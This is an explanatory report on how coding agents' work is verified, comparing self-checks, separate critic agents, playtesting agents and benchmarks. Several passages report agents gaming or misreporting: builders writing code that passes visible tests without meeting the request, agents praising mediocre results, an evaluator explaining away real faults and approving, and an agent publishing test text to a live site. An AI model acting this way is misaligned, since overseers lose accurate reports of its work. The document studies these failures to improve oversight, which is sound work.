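The agent that built a game can run nearly all of these checks itself. It can state properties, examine screenshots, click through the menus, play the levels and then report that everything works. The harness can instead give the checking to a second agent that starts with an empty conversation and receives only the request and the finished work. The two agents may run on the same model with the same tools, so it isn't obvious that the second would notice anything the first missed.

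### Why a builder misjudges its own work

Suppose a person asks for a platform game in which the character loses a life when it falls. They mean falling off the bottom of the screen, but the builder thinks they mean any long drop. The builder writes code that takes away a life after a long drop, and a test that drops the character from a high ledge and checks that it loses a life. The test passes. Rereading the code won't help, because the builder will compare it with the same wrong idea of the request.

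Sion and April (2026) discuss this kind of shared misreading and two other problems in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. A builder that can see the tests may write code that passes them without doing what the person asked. Even a builder that understands the request perfectly tests only what it thought of, so a later change can break untested behavior without anyone noticing.

In their experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. It wrote each service five times, along with its own tests, and all 15 programs were correct. The researchers then ran the tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault. The model's own tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults. A fresh copy of the model, which hadn't seen the conversation in which the services were written, wrote tests that caught 95.4 percent.

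The difference came from details that the builder had coded correctly but never tested. In the payment service, for example, an app can attach a key to a payment request so that sending the request twice doesn't charge the user twice. The key must belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder got this right every time, but its tests accepted a version that tied the key to the session. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten attempts, while the fresh checker caught them in six.

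Tests that the checker wrote from the specification alone, before it saw the code, caught most of the faults. At that stage the checker also raised points that the specification left open, such as whether an empty key is valid. The builder never raised such points. A person's answer to one could prevent the builder and the checker from misreading the specification in the same way. The checker's fresh start may not explain the whole gap, because the checker used about 126,000 tokens per program and the study didn't give the builder the same budget to write more tests.

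Builders also tend to praise their own work. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described agents that confidently praised results a person would call mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a result is good. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related blind spot, in which models miss errors in their own output that they would catch in somebody else's.

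### What has changed since 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence against self-checking. The researchers asked models a question, told them to review their answer, and then asked the question again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one review and 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had stopped the review as soon as the answer matched the known correct one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

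Newer models do better, particularly when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles in which they had to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list held. Such puzzles are hard to solve, but a solution is easy to check by going through the list. Having the models review their own answers removed about 66 percent of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong.

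On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, the gains were smaller, and some models changed up to 13 percent of their answers from right to wrong. The strongest model gained little on these questions, perhaps because it already checks itself while it reasons. In the word game Codenames, where no answer is simply correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored slightly lower.

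An agent also gets feedback that the models in both studies lacked, because it can run its work. If the character falls through the ledge during a test, the builder learns of a fault it might never have found by rereading its code. But it still has to decide what to try and whether the result is good enough. There is no list of conditions for checking appearance and feel, so judging them resembles Codenames more than the logic puzzles.

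### Shared blind spots

A second agent helps only if it catches faults that the first one missed. Suppose the builder and the checker each miss 30 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. But a fault that one model overlooks may be hard for the other to notice too. If m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

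m² + ρm(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that both the builder and the checker miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5 percent. Out of 100 faults, the builder misses 30. An independent checker would catch 21 of those, but a checker with this correlation catches only 10 or 11. If the correlation is 1, the checker catches none.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) includes data that can be used to estimate such a correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. The two checkers found 35 errors in common, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.31.

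Opus and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two fresh reviews by Opus found 64. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, which would explain the difference without any benefit from mixing models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. The study is also small, and a program decided which errors each reviewer had found.

Song found less benefit from a fresh session than Sion and April did. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, a fresh review scored 28.6 percent and a review in the original conversation scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7 percent, significantly worse than a fresh one. The two studies' results may differ because Song's reviewers worked from the text, while the checkers in the other study wrote tests that a program then ran.

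Sion and April found no benefit from changing the model. Tests written by GPT-5.5 caught 85.1 percent of the faults, the same share as the builder's own tests. But GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens as the fresh copy of Claude, so it may just have tested less thoroughly.

Models from different companies can share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. As judges, models also overrated less accurate models, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. The study predates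 current models, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated mistakes between language models and another kind of judge.

A checker can probably gain more independence by using different evidence than by running on a different model. For instance, if the builder misjudged a chart by eye, a script that measures the bars is unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

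Rajasekaran tried to counter self-praise by dividing the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the application. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser and tests the database and the connections behind the interface.

In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before coding each one, it proposed what to build and how to test it. The evaluator flagged anything missing or too vague, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. For one level editor, they settled on 27 criteria. Afterwards the evaluator scored the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each score had a minimum, and if any fell short, the feature failed and the generator received a list of faults.

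Written criteria help partly because they draw attention to what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models find missing steps in written reasoning. The models found 31 percent of the omissions when asked generally to look for errors, and 79 percent when given a list of error types. They wrongly flagged 20 percent of the sound examples in both cases. A prompt that focused on omissions raised detection to 90 percent but also raised false alarms to 50 percent.

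Agreeing on criteria in advance can also lead the builder to work towards those criteria and neglect everything else. Sion and April therefore recommend giving the builder examples of failures but never the checker's tests. For example, an agent could share the rule "a character that lands on a ledge stands on it" without revealing which ledges and jumps the checker will try.

The separate evaluator worked poorly at first. In early runs, it found real faults, explained them away as unimportant, and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was still much easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

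One test was a request for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced one that looked plausible, but nothing in the game responded to the keyboard because the code connecting the characters to the running game was broken. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), Anthropic staff report that the three-agent version took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's, but its game worked. The evaluator had still let some faults through. A character that jumped onto a platform ended up overlapping it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

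To build a music production program, Rajasekaran used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't need to build one feature at a time. The evaluator now tested the application only after a long stretch of building. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that several central features were only for display. The user could see audio clips on the timeline but couldn't drag them, and the effects had no visual editors. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, a fault that a screenshot would not have shown.

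The finished program let an agent set the tempo, write a melody and add drums, but people who listened to the results judged the music poor. Claude couldn't hear it, so neither the builder nor the evaluator could notice a dull melody or a muddy mix by listening. Separating their roles couldn't help with this.

These cases don't show how much the evaluator contributed. The three-agent game maker also had a planner, a more ambitious specification and far more computing time than the single agent. To compare ways of checking, researchers need to keep the task and the builder the same.

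### Seventeen designs for checking

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, made such a comparison with seven coding models. They tested 17 designs in four layers, according to when the harness intervenes:

- **Initial instructions** tell the builder at the start to run its work, inspect the result and fix what is wrong.
- **Reminders** repeat this while it works, either after each edit or every few turns.
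- **Completion gates** send the builder back when it tries to finish. Some ask it to inspect or run its work again. Others tell it that a check has found the task incomplete, although no check has taken place.
- **Independent review** gives the work to a separate critic, which can run it but not change it. The builder then gets one chance to act on the critic's findings.

The same inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, served as the critic for every builder. Zhang and colleagues first used about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks with automatic grading. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has faults to fix in existing software. The table gives the average change in the percentage of tasks solved, from the worst to the best design in each layer:

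| Layer | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Independent review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Independent review raised the total cost by 0 to 25 percent. The gates that rejected the work without giving a reason raised it by 48 to 76 percent, because the builder often kept working for a dozen or more steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the best result with these gates nearly matched the best result with review, so some of the benefit of review may come simply from sending the builder back to work.

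In one task, the builder, MiniMax-M2.5, had to write a search pattern for dates in log entries that contain an internet address. The pattern passed the builder's own tests but worked only if the date came after the address. The critic tried an entry with the date first, which the pattern missed, and the builder fixed the fault. By contrast, when a completion gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a web server, the model published test text to the live pages, left it there and failed the task.

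### VisualBench

To study work that people have to see and use, Zhang and colleagues created VisualBench. Its 18 tasks include a platform game, a spreadsheet, an animated poster and a simulation of cloth. Raters from an internal company data team compared pairs of results from the same builder on the same task, one made with extra checking and one without. The results were shown side by side in random order, and the raters didn't know which was which. For the brick-breaking game, for example, they played a level, caught a power-up, lost all their balls, restarted, and reloaded the page to see whether the high score remained.

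The researchers tested one design from each of the first three layers, plus four kinds of independent review. The critic received either the builder's changes alone or the changes plus the builder's full record of reasoning and actions. In half of the reviews, it also had to inspect the result visually. *Net preference* is the percentage of comparisons a design won minus the percentage it lost. The last column averages six of the seven builders, for a reason explained below the table.

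| Design | All seven builders | Without Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | −3.2 | −3.5 |
| Reminders after edits | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Recheck before finishing | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Review of changes | +21.2 | +11.0 |
| Review of changes, with visual inspection | +23.8 | +12.7 |
| Review of full record | +13.2 | +3.6 |
| Review of full record, with visual inspection | +21.6 | +9.8 |

The builder Qwen3.8-Max scored between +71 and +92 with independent review, while no other builder scored above +28. It gained almost nothing from the other designs. A single round of review seems unlikely to improve one model's work so much more than the other models', so the last column is probably a better guide. Independent review still leads in that column, but its lead is about half as large, and a review of the full record is barely better than a recheck by the builder.

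The instructions and reminders already told the builder to render its work and try the controls, but the results were still poor, which suggests that forgetting to look isn't the only problem. Builders may look and accept what they see, or try only the controls they expect to work.

### What the critic should receive

Reviews of the changes alone did better on VisualBench than reviews of the full record, and all seven builders benefited from them. The most likely explanation is that the record contains the builder's interpretation of the task and its claims of success. A critic that reads "tested the jump, works correctly" may skip testing the jump, even though it has been instructed to treat every claim as unproven. A list of changes shows where to look and reveals much less of what the builder believed. The record is also longer, and on the coding benchmarks it raised the critic's cost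 by 29 to 43 percent.

The study doesn't test this explanation directly, and the pattern doesn't hold on Terminal-Bench. There, critics that saw the full record produced gains of 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for critics that didn't. In command-line work, the record may contain facts that the file changes don't show, such as which services the builder started.

For visual inspection, the critic was given a viewing tool and had to render the work, operate anything interactive and look again afterwards. For animations, it had to compare two frames several seconds apart, since identical frames would mean that nothing was moving. A verdict on appearance counted as invalid if the critic had not inspected the work this way.

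Giving critics a visual inspection tool and requiring them to use it raised the score by 8.4 points when they reviewed the full record, but by only 2.6 when they reviewed the changes. Critics with the full record may have relied more on the builder's account until they had to look for themselves. With DeepSeek V4-Flash as the builder, however, visual inspection lowered the score in both kinds of review. The comparison can't separate the effect of having the tool from that of having to use it.

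VisualBench is a small internal benchmark, and its results may not hold for other tasks or raters. All the reviews used one critic model, so they don't show how much the choice of critic matters. The same model also described the screen to builders that couldn't process images while they worked, so in those runs the builder and the critic could easily have missed the same visual faults.

Adding more critics of the same kind brought modest gains. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7 percent with one critic, 64.4 percent with two and 65.8 percent with four. One would expect small gains if the critics miss many of the same errors.

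### When a separate checker isn't worth it

A checker costs money and takes time on every task, but it can improve only work that has faults. Rajasekaran found that Opus 4.6 could handle on its own many tasks for which Opus 4.5 had needed the evaluator. On those tasks, the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead", though it still helped with features at the limit of what the model could do. Newer models will be able to do more without it.

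In Sion and April's study, the builder got all 15 programs right, so the checker could only raise false alarms. A rule that blocked any program with a failed test would have blocked 14 of the 15. A bug in the harness, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed, caused six of these blocks. Even without that bug, the rule would have blocked eight correct programs, although only 0.7 percent of the checker's tests were wrong. Small error rates add up when a program has to pass many tests, as with flaky screenshot tests.

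The false alarms did no lasting damage, because the builder could reject an objection that contradicted the specification. In one run, the builder correctly explained that the failures came from how the harness called the tests. The checker's tests could still be useful after a later change, since they covered behaviour that the builder's tests had missed.

The cost of a separate checker depends heavily on the design. Anthropic's game maker cost more than 20 times as much as the version built by a single agent, but much of that paid for a larger application. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a cheap critic added at most a quarter to the total cost on the coding benchmarks and still improved the work of more expensive builders. But Song's cheapest reviewer did no better than a reviewer using the builder's own model. A cheap critic may need to run the work to be useful, because a failed run is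 evidence regardless of the critic's ability.

Rajasekaran removed one part of the harness at a time to see whether the results got worse. A team could do the same whenever it switches to a new model, by building a few typical applications with and without the checker and having people try both versions.

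## How much seeing and playing improve the finished work

An agent can find a fault and still deliver work that is no better, because it fails to repair the fault or breaks something else in the process. Researchers measure what seeing and playing contribute by comparing finished work from agents that could use the running program with finished work from agents that couldn't.

Running the program can help an agent in two ways. It can provide *feedback*, as when an agent watches the character in the platform game fall through a ledge and learns that its code is wrong. It can also supply a *missing requirement*, as when the first level must match a sketch that appears only on the game's title screen. An agent that never opens the game can't know where the ledges belong, however carefully it tests its code. If an agent does better because it saw the sketch, the improvement comes from reading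 the rest of its instructions, not from checking its work better.

### The same repairs with and without the screen

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CUA-SWE* on 105 tasks: 36 on web pages, 29 on games, 20 on mobile apps and 20 on operations (configuring and monitoring running services). Agents tried the tasks with two kinds of access. *Code-only* access let them read and edit the source code, build the program, run tests and write their own scripts. *Hybrid* access also let them take screenshots of the running application and click, drag and type in it.

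Hidden tests then applied the agent's edits to a clean copy of the program and checked that the requested behaviour worked, that certain existing behaviour still worked, and that the agent had changed only what it was allowed to change. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that its tests rejected the original program and some plausible partial repairs, and accepted a correct repair.

GPT-6 Astra did best. It solved 59.9 percent of tasks with hybrid access and 11.3 percent with code-only access, giving each of the four areas equal weight. That is a gain of 48.6 points, but most of it came from missing requirements. In 63 of the 105 tasks, part of what the agent had to build appeared only in the application's own materials, such as a drawing, a reference card or a policy displayed on a live page. In the other 42, the written instruction and the readable code specified everything.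 The table gives the average success of the eight models that tried all four areas with both kinds of access:

| Tasks | Where the requirements were | Number of tasks | Code-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Text and code | 22 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Web | Partly in the application's materials | 14 | 8.9% | 50.9% |
| Games | Text and code | 20 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Games | Partly in the application's materials | 9 | 2.8% | 26.4% |
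| Operations | Partly in the application's materials | 20 | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Mobile | Partly in the application's materials | 20 | 0.6% | 39.4% |

Access to the screen made no difference on average when text and code specified the task. Astra solved 47 more tasks with hybrid access than without it, and 41 of those had requirements in the application's materials. In one mobile task, the agent had to make gears with 23 connections between them turn as an assembly drawing showed. The drawing wasn't in the source code, so testing could not have replaced seeing it.

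The two kinds of help can be hard to tell apart in a single task. In the space game Captain Callisto, collecting one item made the inventory counter jump from 0/2 to 2/2. The agent had to correct the count without breaking the removal of collected cargo or the end of the level. It could get feedback by reproducing the fault in play, editing the code and playing again. But it also needed the screen to learn the full rule, because a scanner in the running game shows how the player's route affects the credit for cargo. The benchmark labels its only task about collecting cargo in this game, apparently this one, as depending on the application's materials.

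Agents with code-only access could also check a good deal of their work. In one task, a bug in the number puzzle 2048 let a key held down during a restart change the new board. Claude Fable 5 loaded the game's code into a script, simulated held keys and restarts, and compared the boards. Its repair passed the hidden tests, although it had never seen the game. The comparison with code-only access therefore measures what the screen adds for an agent that can already run code, as many can.

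### Correct repairs that didn't count

Claude Sonnet 5 scored zero on web tasks with hybrid access partly because of how Wang and colleagues scored them. With that access, a repair counted only if the agent had looked at screenshots and hadn't used a forbidden route, such as reading the page's structure or requesting data directly from the server. The model repaired 18 of the 36 web tasks correctly, compared with three with code-only access, but none of the 18 counted, so its official score fell from 8.3 percent to zero.

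Across the eight models, the rule excluded 35 correct web repairs made with hybrid access. The published results don't divide these by type of task, but only 14 web tasks had requirements in the application's materials, so at least four of Sonnet's 18 repairs were on tasks that text and code fully specified. By the same reasoning, so were at least two of Claude Opus 4.8's repairs. If every correct repair had counted, hybrid access would have raised success on fully specified web tasks by 3 to 20 points.

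The rule makes sense for measuring what an agent can do by sight, but someone who wants a working web page won't mind if the agent read the page's structure. The excluded repairs suggest that access to the running page may help more than the official scores show, though they aren't evidence that looking at the page helps.

For games, the rule excluded only five correct repairs, and counting them could raise the gain on fully specified tasks to at most 2.5 points. Chance is a bigger concern, because the comparison used one attempt per task. Three of the models tried the games twice more with hybrid access, and each averaged 10 to 13 points more over the three attempts than in the first. The first attempts may therefore understate what the screen adds, but Wang and colleagues don't report repeated code-only attempts for comparison.

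### When the screen gave useful feedback

The effect of hybrid access also varied by model, which the average doesn't show. On the 22 fully specified web tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 6 with code-only access and 12 with hybrid access, while most of the other models gained little or did worse. On the 20 fully specified games, Astra solved 5 with either kind of access.

One web task shows how a strong agent can use what it sees. A drawing program resized groups of objects incorrectly. Astra repaired the resizing, then dragged an object beyond the edge of its frame and found that it could no longer select the object. It fixed this too, repeated the drag and passed the hidden tests. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 repaired the resizing but not the selection fault. The written instructions covered both behaviours, and seeing the screen helped Astra check its work against them.

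Wang and colleagues also examined 116 attempts in which an agent with hybrid access had edited the code, and recorded whether it tried the relevant behaviour again after its last substantial edit. Those that did succeeded more often:

| Area | Checked after the last edit | Didn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Games | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| Operations | 68.1% | 5.9% |
| Mobile | 83.7% | 10.6% |

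These figures can't show that the final check caused the success. An agent may run out of time on a hard task before it can check anything, and the figures include tasks with missing requirements. The difference is smallest for games, where in 13 of 31 attempts the reviewers couldn't tell whether the agent had checked. Looking more often wasn't associated with success either. Astra viewed a median of 7.5 images in its successful web attempts and 19 in its failed ones, probably because it kept looking when it was stuck.

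Seeing a fault doesn't guarantee a repair. In one version of Flappy Bird, a short flap produced an upward push of 120 when the target was 220. The agent changed the code and reloaded the game but saw 120 again, and the attempt failed. In Core Ball, where the player fires pins at a turning core, an agent made a repair and then played through four successful shots and a restart, but its work still failed the hidden tests. The game registered each hit at the next step of its simulation instead of at the exact moment of contact, and a pin that should have bounced off still took up a place on the core. Ordinary play is unlikely to reveal an error that small.

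### Adding a player while the game is being built

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, studied new games instead of repairs. Their benchmark, PlaytestArena, has 200 requests for browser games in eight genres. Human experts wrote 1,548 criteria for the finished games, such as whether enemies move towards the player. Every criterion had to follow from the request, so the builders had all the requirements from the start.

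The researchers compared three ways of building each game:

- **One pass.** The model writes the whole game at once and never runs it.
- **Build and run.** An existing system called OpenGame builds the game, runs it and repairs it until it compiles and stays running without a crash.
- **Build and play.** In the researchers' own system, Play2Code, a GUI agent also plays each version with a mouse and keyboard. It sees neither the code nor the criteria. It sends the builder a summary and a list of suggested fixes, and the builder decides which to make. This can go on for up to five rounds.

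A separate GUI agent, running on GPT-5.5, then played the finished games and marked each criterion as passed or failed. Averaged over three models, the games met 29.7 percent of the criteria when the model wrote them in one pass, 52.2 percent when it could build and run them, and 66.8 percent with a playtester. With GPT-5.4, the cost per game also rose, from about $5 to $12 to $17, so some of the improvement may come from extra work of any kind.

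Play2Code also has a memory that OpenGame lacks. Its agents keep notes on earlier versions of the current game and on lessons from other games. To separate play from memory, Huang and colleagues removed parts of the system, using GPT-5.4 throughout:

| System | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| OpenGame | 55.7% |
| Play2Code without a playtester, all memory kept | 58.7% |
| Play2Code with a playtester, no memory | 64.1% |
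| Play2Code with a playtester, notes on the current game only | 69.3% |
| Complete Play2Code | 72.3% |

Removing the playtester lowered the score by 13.6 points and removing the memory lowered it by 8.2, so play contributed more. The builders knew the requirements in every version, so this comparison is much better evidence that feedback helps than the overall result in Wang and colleagues' study.

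Without the playtester, the builder reread its code and reasoned about what might go wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that playing through the screen beats other ways of testing a game. The builder had no script that, for instance, pressed the jump key and read the character's height. Such a script might have found many of the same faults using fewer resources.

The playtester also accepted games too easily. It could end the process early only by reporting, with high confidence, that it had completed the game or reached an ending. It did so in 93.5 percent of tasks, yet the finished games failed about a third of their criteria. A player can reach the end of a game that lacks several requested features. The builder also wrote the playtester's guide, so any misreading of the request could have carried over to the playtester.

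### How the agents compare with human players

A playtester that can't play well may miss later parts of a game or mistake its own errors for faults in the game. Huang and colleagues therefore had three GUI agents and three people play 118 levels from 20 other games. Within 20 attempts at each level, the people passed 92 percent of the levels, GPT-5.4 82 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 79 percent and Kimi K2.5 72 percent.

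The gap was widest in platform games. With ten attempts per level, people passed 87 percent of levels and the agents 55 to 66 percent, mostly because they mistimed their jumps. The researchers left out shooters and other fast action games, where slow responses would have hurt the agents more.

People also gave better feedback than the playtesting agent. For 50 games, Huang and colleagues replaced the agent with computer science students who played each version and wrote reports. The resulting games scored higher after every round than those made with the agent's feedback. The agent came close in the early rounds, but people kept finding subtle faults in the later ones. This test used only games on which Play2Code had made moderate gains, so the gap could differ for other games.

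The feedback also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 mostly reported broken functions and unresponsive controls, while nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about appearance. Sonnet 4.6's comments were more evenly spread, with more about pacing and difficulty. A team that uses one model as its only playtester may therefore get a lopsided list of faults.

### Can the judge be trusted?

All these scores depend on the GPT-5.5 judge. Three people who didn't know how each game had been made played games for all 200 requests and marked the same criteria. The judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other, on 87.9 percent of criteria compared with 91.4 percent. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.66 between the judge and people and 0.68 between people.

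When Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the games that GPT-5.4 had built, their scores differed by a few points, but all three judges put Play2Code about 17 points ahead of OpenGame. The judges could still share a weakness. In four of the 50 play sessions reviewed, the agent misunderstood the game or failed to reach a valid state. In one kind of mistake, it overlooked a small, faint control and concluded that the game couldn't start.

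A judge that only watches recordings is probably less reliable than one that acts in the game. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging behaviours that people had labelled in 100 games built by agents. Programs that performed actions in the game and observed the result had a balanced accuracy of 92.59 percent, compared with 78.41 percent for a model that judged video. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on working behaviours and the accuracy on faulty ones, so a judge that passed everything would score 50 percent. This fits the weaknesses of image judges described earlier.

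### Complete games in the Godot engine

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge of that kind to measure how well agents build complete games. It has 140 written specifications for 2D games in Godot, an open-source game engine. An agent must deliver a working project and up to ten recordings of key presses and mouse clicks that demonstrate the game. The harness replays these inputs in a fresh copy of the project and films the result. GPT-5.5 then marks two frames per second of the film against a hidden rubric. Because the agent chooses what to demonstrate, the judge can miss faults that the recorded inputs don't trigger.

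When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, scored 41.46 percent. It did better on the rules of the games (55.34) than on the amount of playable content (39.48) or art and presentation (36.86).

Luo and colleagues conclude that seeing the rendered game helps agents debug it, but they didn't compare agents with and without screenshots. They counted how often agents looked:

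| Model | Screenshots per game | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.4 | 30.65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | 41.46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9 | 39.49% |

GPT-5.5 took about a seventh as many screenshots as Opus and scored almost as well, while Kimi took the most and scored the lowest. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether screenshots help. The better evidence is a single example in which Kimi used screenshots to find and correct misplaced units and missing highlights in a tactical battle game.

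The judge scored games slightly higher than people did, averaging 26.02 percent against their 22.69 on 13 games built by Kimi. Its scores were too high for content and art, and too low for how easy the display was to read. For idle games, which largely play themselves, they were almost nine points too high. The scores barely changed when it marked the same recordings ten times, so repeating the judgement wouldn't correct the bias.

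Newer models do far better. In *Recursive Game Creator* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 71.26 percent on 45 tasks selected from the benchmark, though the selection means this score can't safely be compared directly with 41.46. A harness that revised each game over several rounds raised Astra's score to 72.70 after the first round and 77.89 after the third. Action games scored below Astra's unaided result in the first two rounds and above it in the third, perhaps because changes to controls, collisions and combat affect one another and need several cycles of playtesting and revision. The overall gain reflects extra work and the rest of the harness as well as playtesting.

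*From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) reports larger gains from playtesting. Its benchmark gives agents a full design document and an empty project in one of five game engines, and a hidden evaluator plays the result with real inputs. The agents' games reached the ending in only 16 percent of runs. Three models scored 14.1 to 24.3 points higher when given a *skill* (a package of instructions an agent can load) that told them to playtest against the requirements and repair what failed.

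In VisualBench, by contrast, telling builders to render their work and try the controls did not improve the result. Working through a design document one requirement at a time may be more effective than a general instruction to look. But because the skill combines this with playtesting, part of the gain may come from rereading the document.

### Still images and video during development

What an agent learns by looking also depends on the kind of visual feedback it gets. *GameDevBench* (2026) gives agents smaller development tasks in Godot, based on tutorials and marked by automatic tests, and offers them two kinds of visual feedback. One is a screenshot of the Godot editor, which shows the scene, a list of its objects and their settings. The other is a video of the running game, with instructions for using Godot's own recording function. Without these instructions, agents often ignored or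 misused the function.

The editor screenshot doesn't show what the game's camera sees. In the platform game, it could show every ledge in the right place while the player sees only empty sky because the camera points elsewhere. A video would show both the camera fault and the fall through the ledge. But agents usually split a video into still frames first, so they can miss brief faults.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists later results on this benchmark for 21 combinations of model and harness across 333 tasks. These results can help a team choose an agent, but they can't show how much the images and video add, because the models and harnesses differ in many ways at once.

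### Feedback or missing requirements?

The studies reach different results partly because they withheld different things from the agents:

| Study | Requirements available without the screen? | What the researchers compared | Change in score | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, tasks with requirements in the application | Only in part | Code and scripts, with and without the screen | +24 to +48 points | Seeing supplies missing requirements |
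| Wang and colleagues, fully specified tasks | Yes | Code and scripts, with and without the screen | About 0 on average | Little benefit from feedback, except for the strongest model on web tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Playing the game or rereading the code | +13.6 points | Playing helps verification |
| *From Code to Playable Systems* | Yes | With and without a playtesting skill | +14.1 to +24.3 points | Playing helps verification, mixed with closer attention to requirements |
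| *Recursive Game Creator* | Yes | One model with and without a harness for revision | +6.6 points | Repeated revision helps, with play as one part |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Number of screenshots by model | No controlled comparison | Neither |

The results differ most clearly between the fully specified tasks, where seeing the screen added almost nothing on average, and Play2Code, where a playtester added 13.6 points. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' code-only agents could still run the program's code and simulate key presses, as Fable did with 2048, while the builder in Play2Code could only reread its work without a playtester.

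The tasks also differed. A repair task usually describes the fault, so the agent knows what to test and can often write a script for it. A new game may have a dozen unreported faults that the agent has to find first. Play is good at finding them, and agents in BugGym even found faults that nobody had planted. The scoring also favours play on new games, because each repaired feature raises the share of criteria met, whereas a repair task gives no credit until every test passes.

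An agent should therefore open any drawings, reference images and live pages before it writes code, because a missing requirement can make all its later tests wrong. A script may be enough for a fault that somebody has already described. Playing is most likely to help with new work that has many interacting parts, but none of these studies compares playing with scripted tests on the same new games at the same cost.

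## What imperfect checks do over a long task

An agent working overnight produces many pieces of work, and the harness accepts or rejects each one before the agent moves on. If the agent is adding 20 features to the platform game, such as moving ledges, a shop and save files, a check that is usually right can still leave several faults in the finished game.

### The chance that accepted work is correct

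Let c be the chance that a feature is correct when it reaches the check, s the chance that a correct feature passes, and e the chance that a faulty feature passes. A feature is correct and passes with probability cs, and it is faulty and passes with probability (1 − c)e. The chance that a feature is correct, given that it passed, is therefore

cs / [cs + (1 − c)e]

The table uses c = 0.6 and s = 0.95, and assumes that the 20 features are independent:

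| Check | Accepted feature is correct | All 20 are correct | Average number of faulty features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.004% | 8 |
| e = 0.3 | 83% | 2% | 3.5 |
| e = 0.05 | 97% | 50% | 0.7 |

An e of 0.3 isn't unusually bad. It was about 0.2 for the GUI agent that Nukrai and colleagues tested and about 0.4 for Jia and colleagues' game verifier. The value of s matters much less here. Lowering s from 0.95 to 0.8 would make the agent redo more correct work, but would reduce the 83 percent only to 80.

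### When features depend on each other

Features of a real game share code, so their faults tend to occur together. If the 20 features were either all correct or all faulty, the chance of a faultless game with the weaker check would be 83 percent instead of 2 percent, but the average number of faulty features would still be 3.5.

But dependence can also make later features more likely to fail. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 73 tasks taken from the histories of open-source projects. Each task has 2 to 10 stages, each extending the same feature. Ten coding agents worked through the stages in one continuous session. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results and had to build on whatever they had written.

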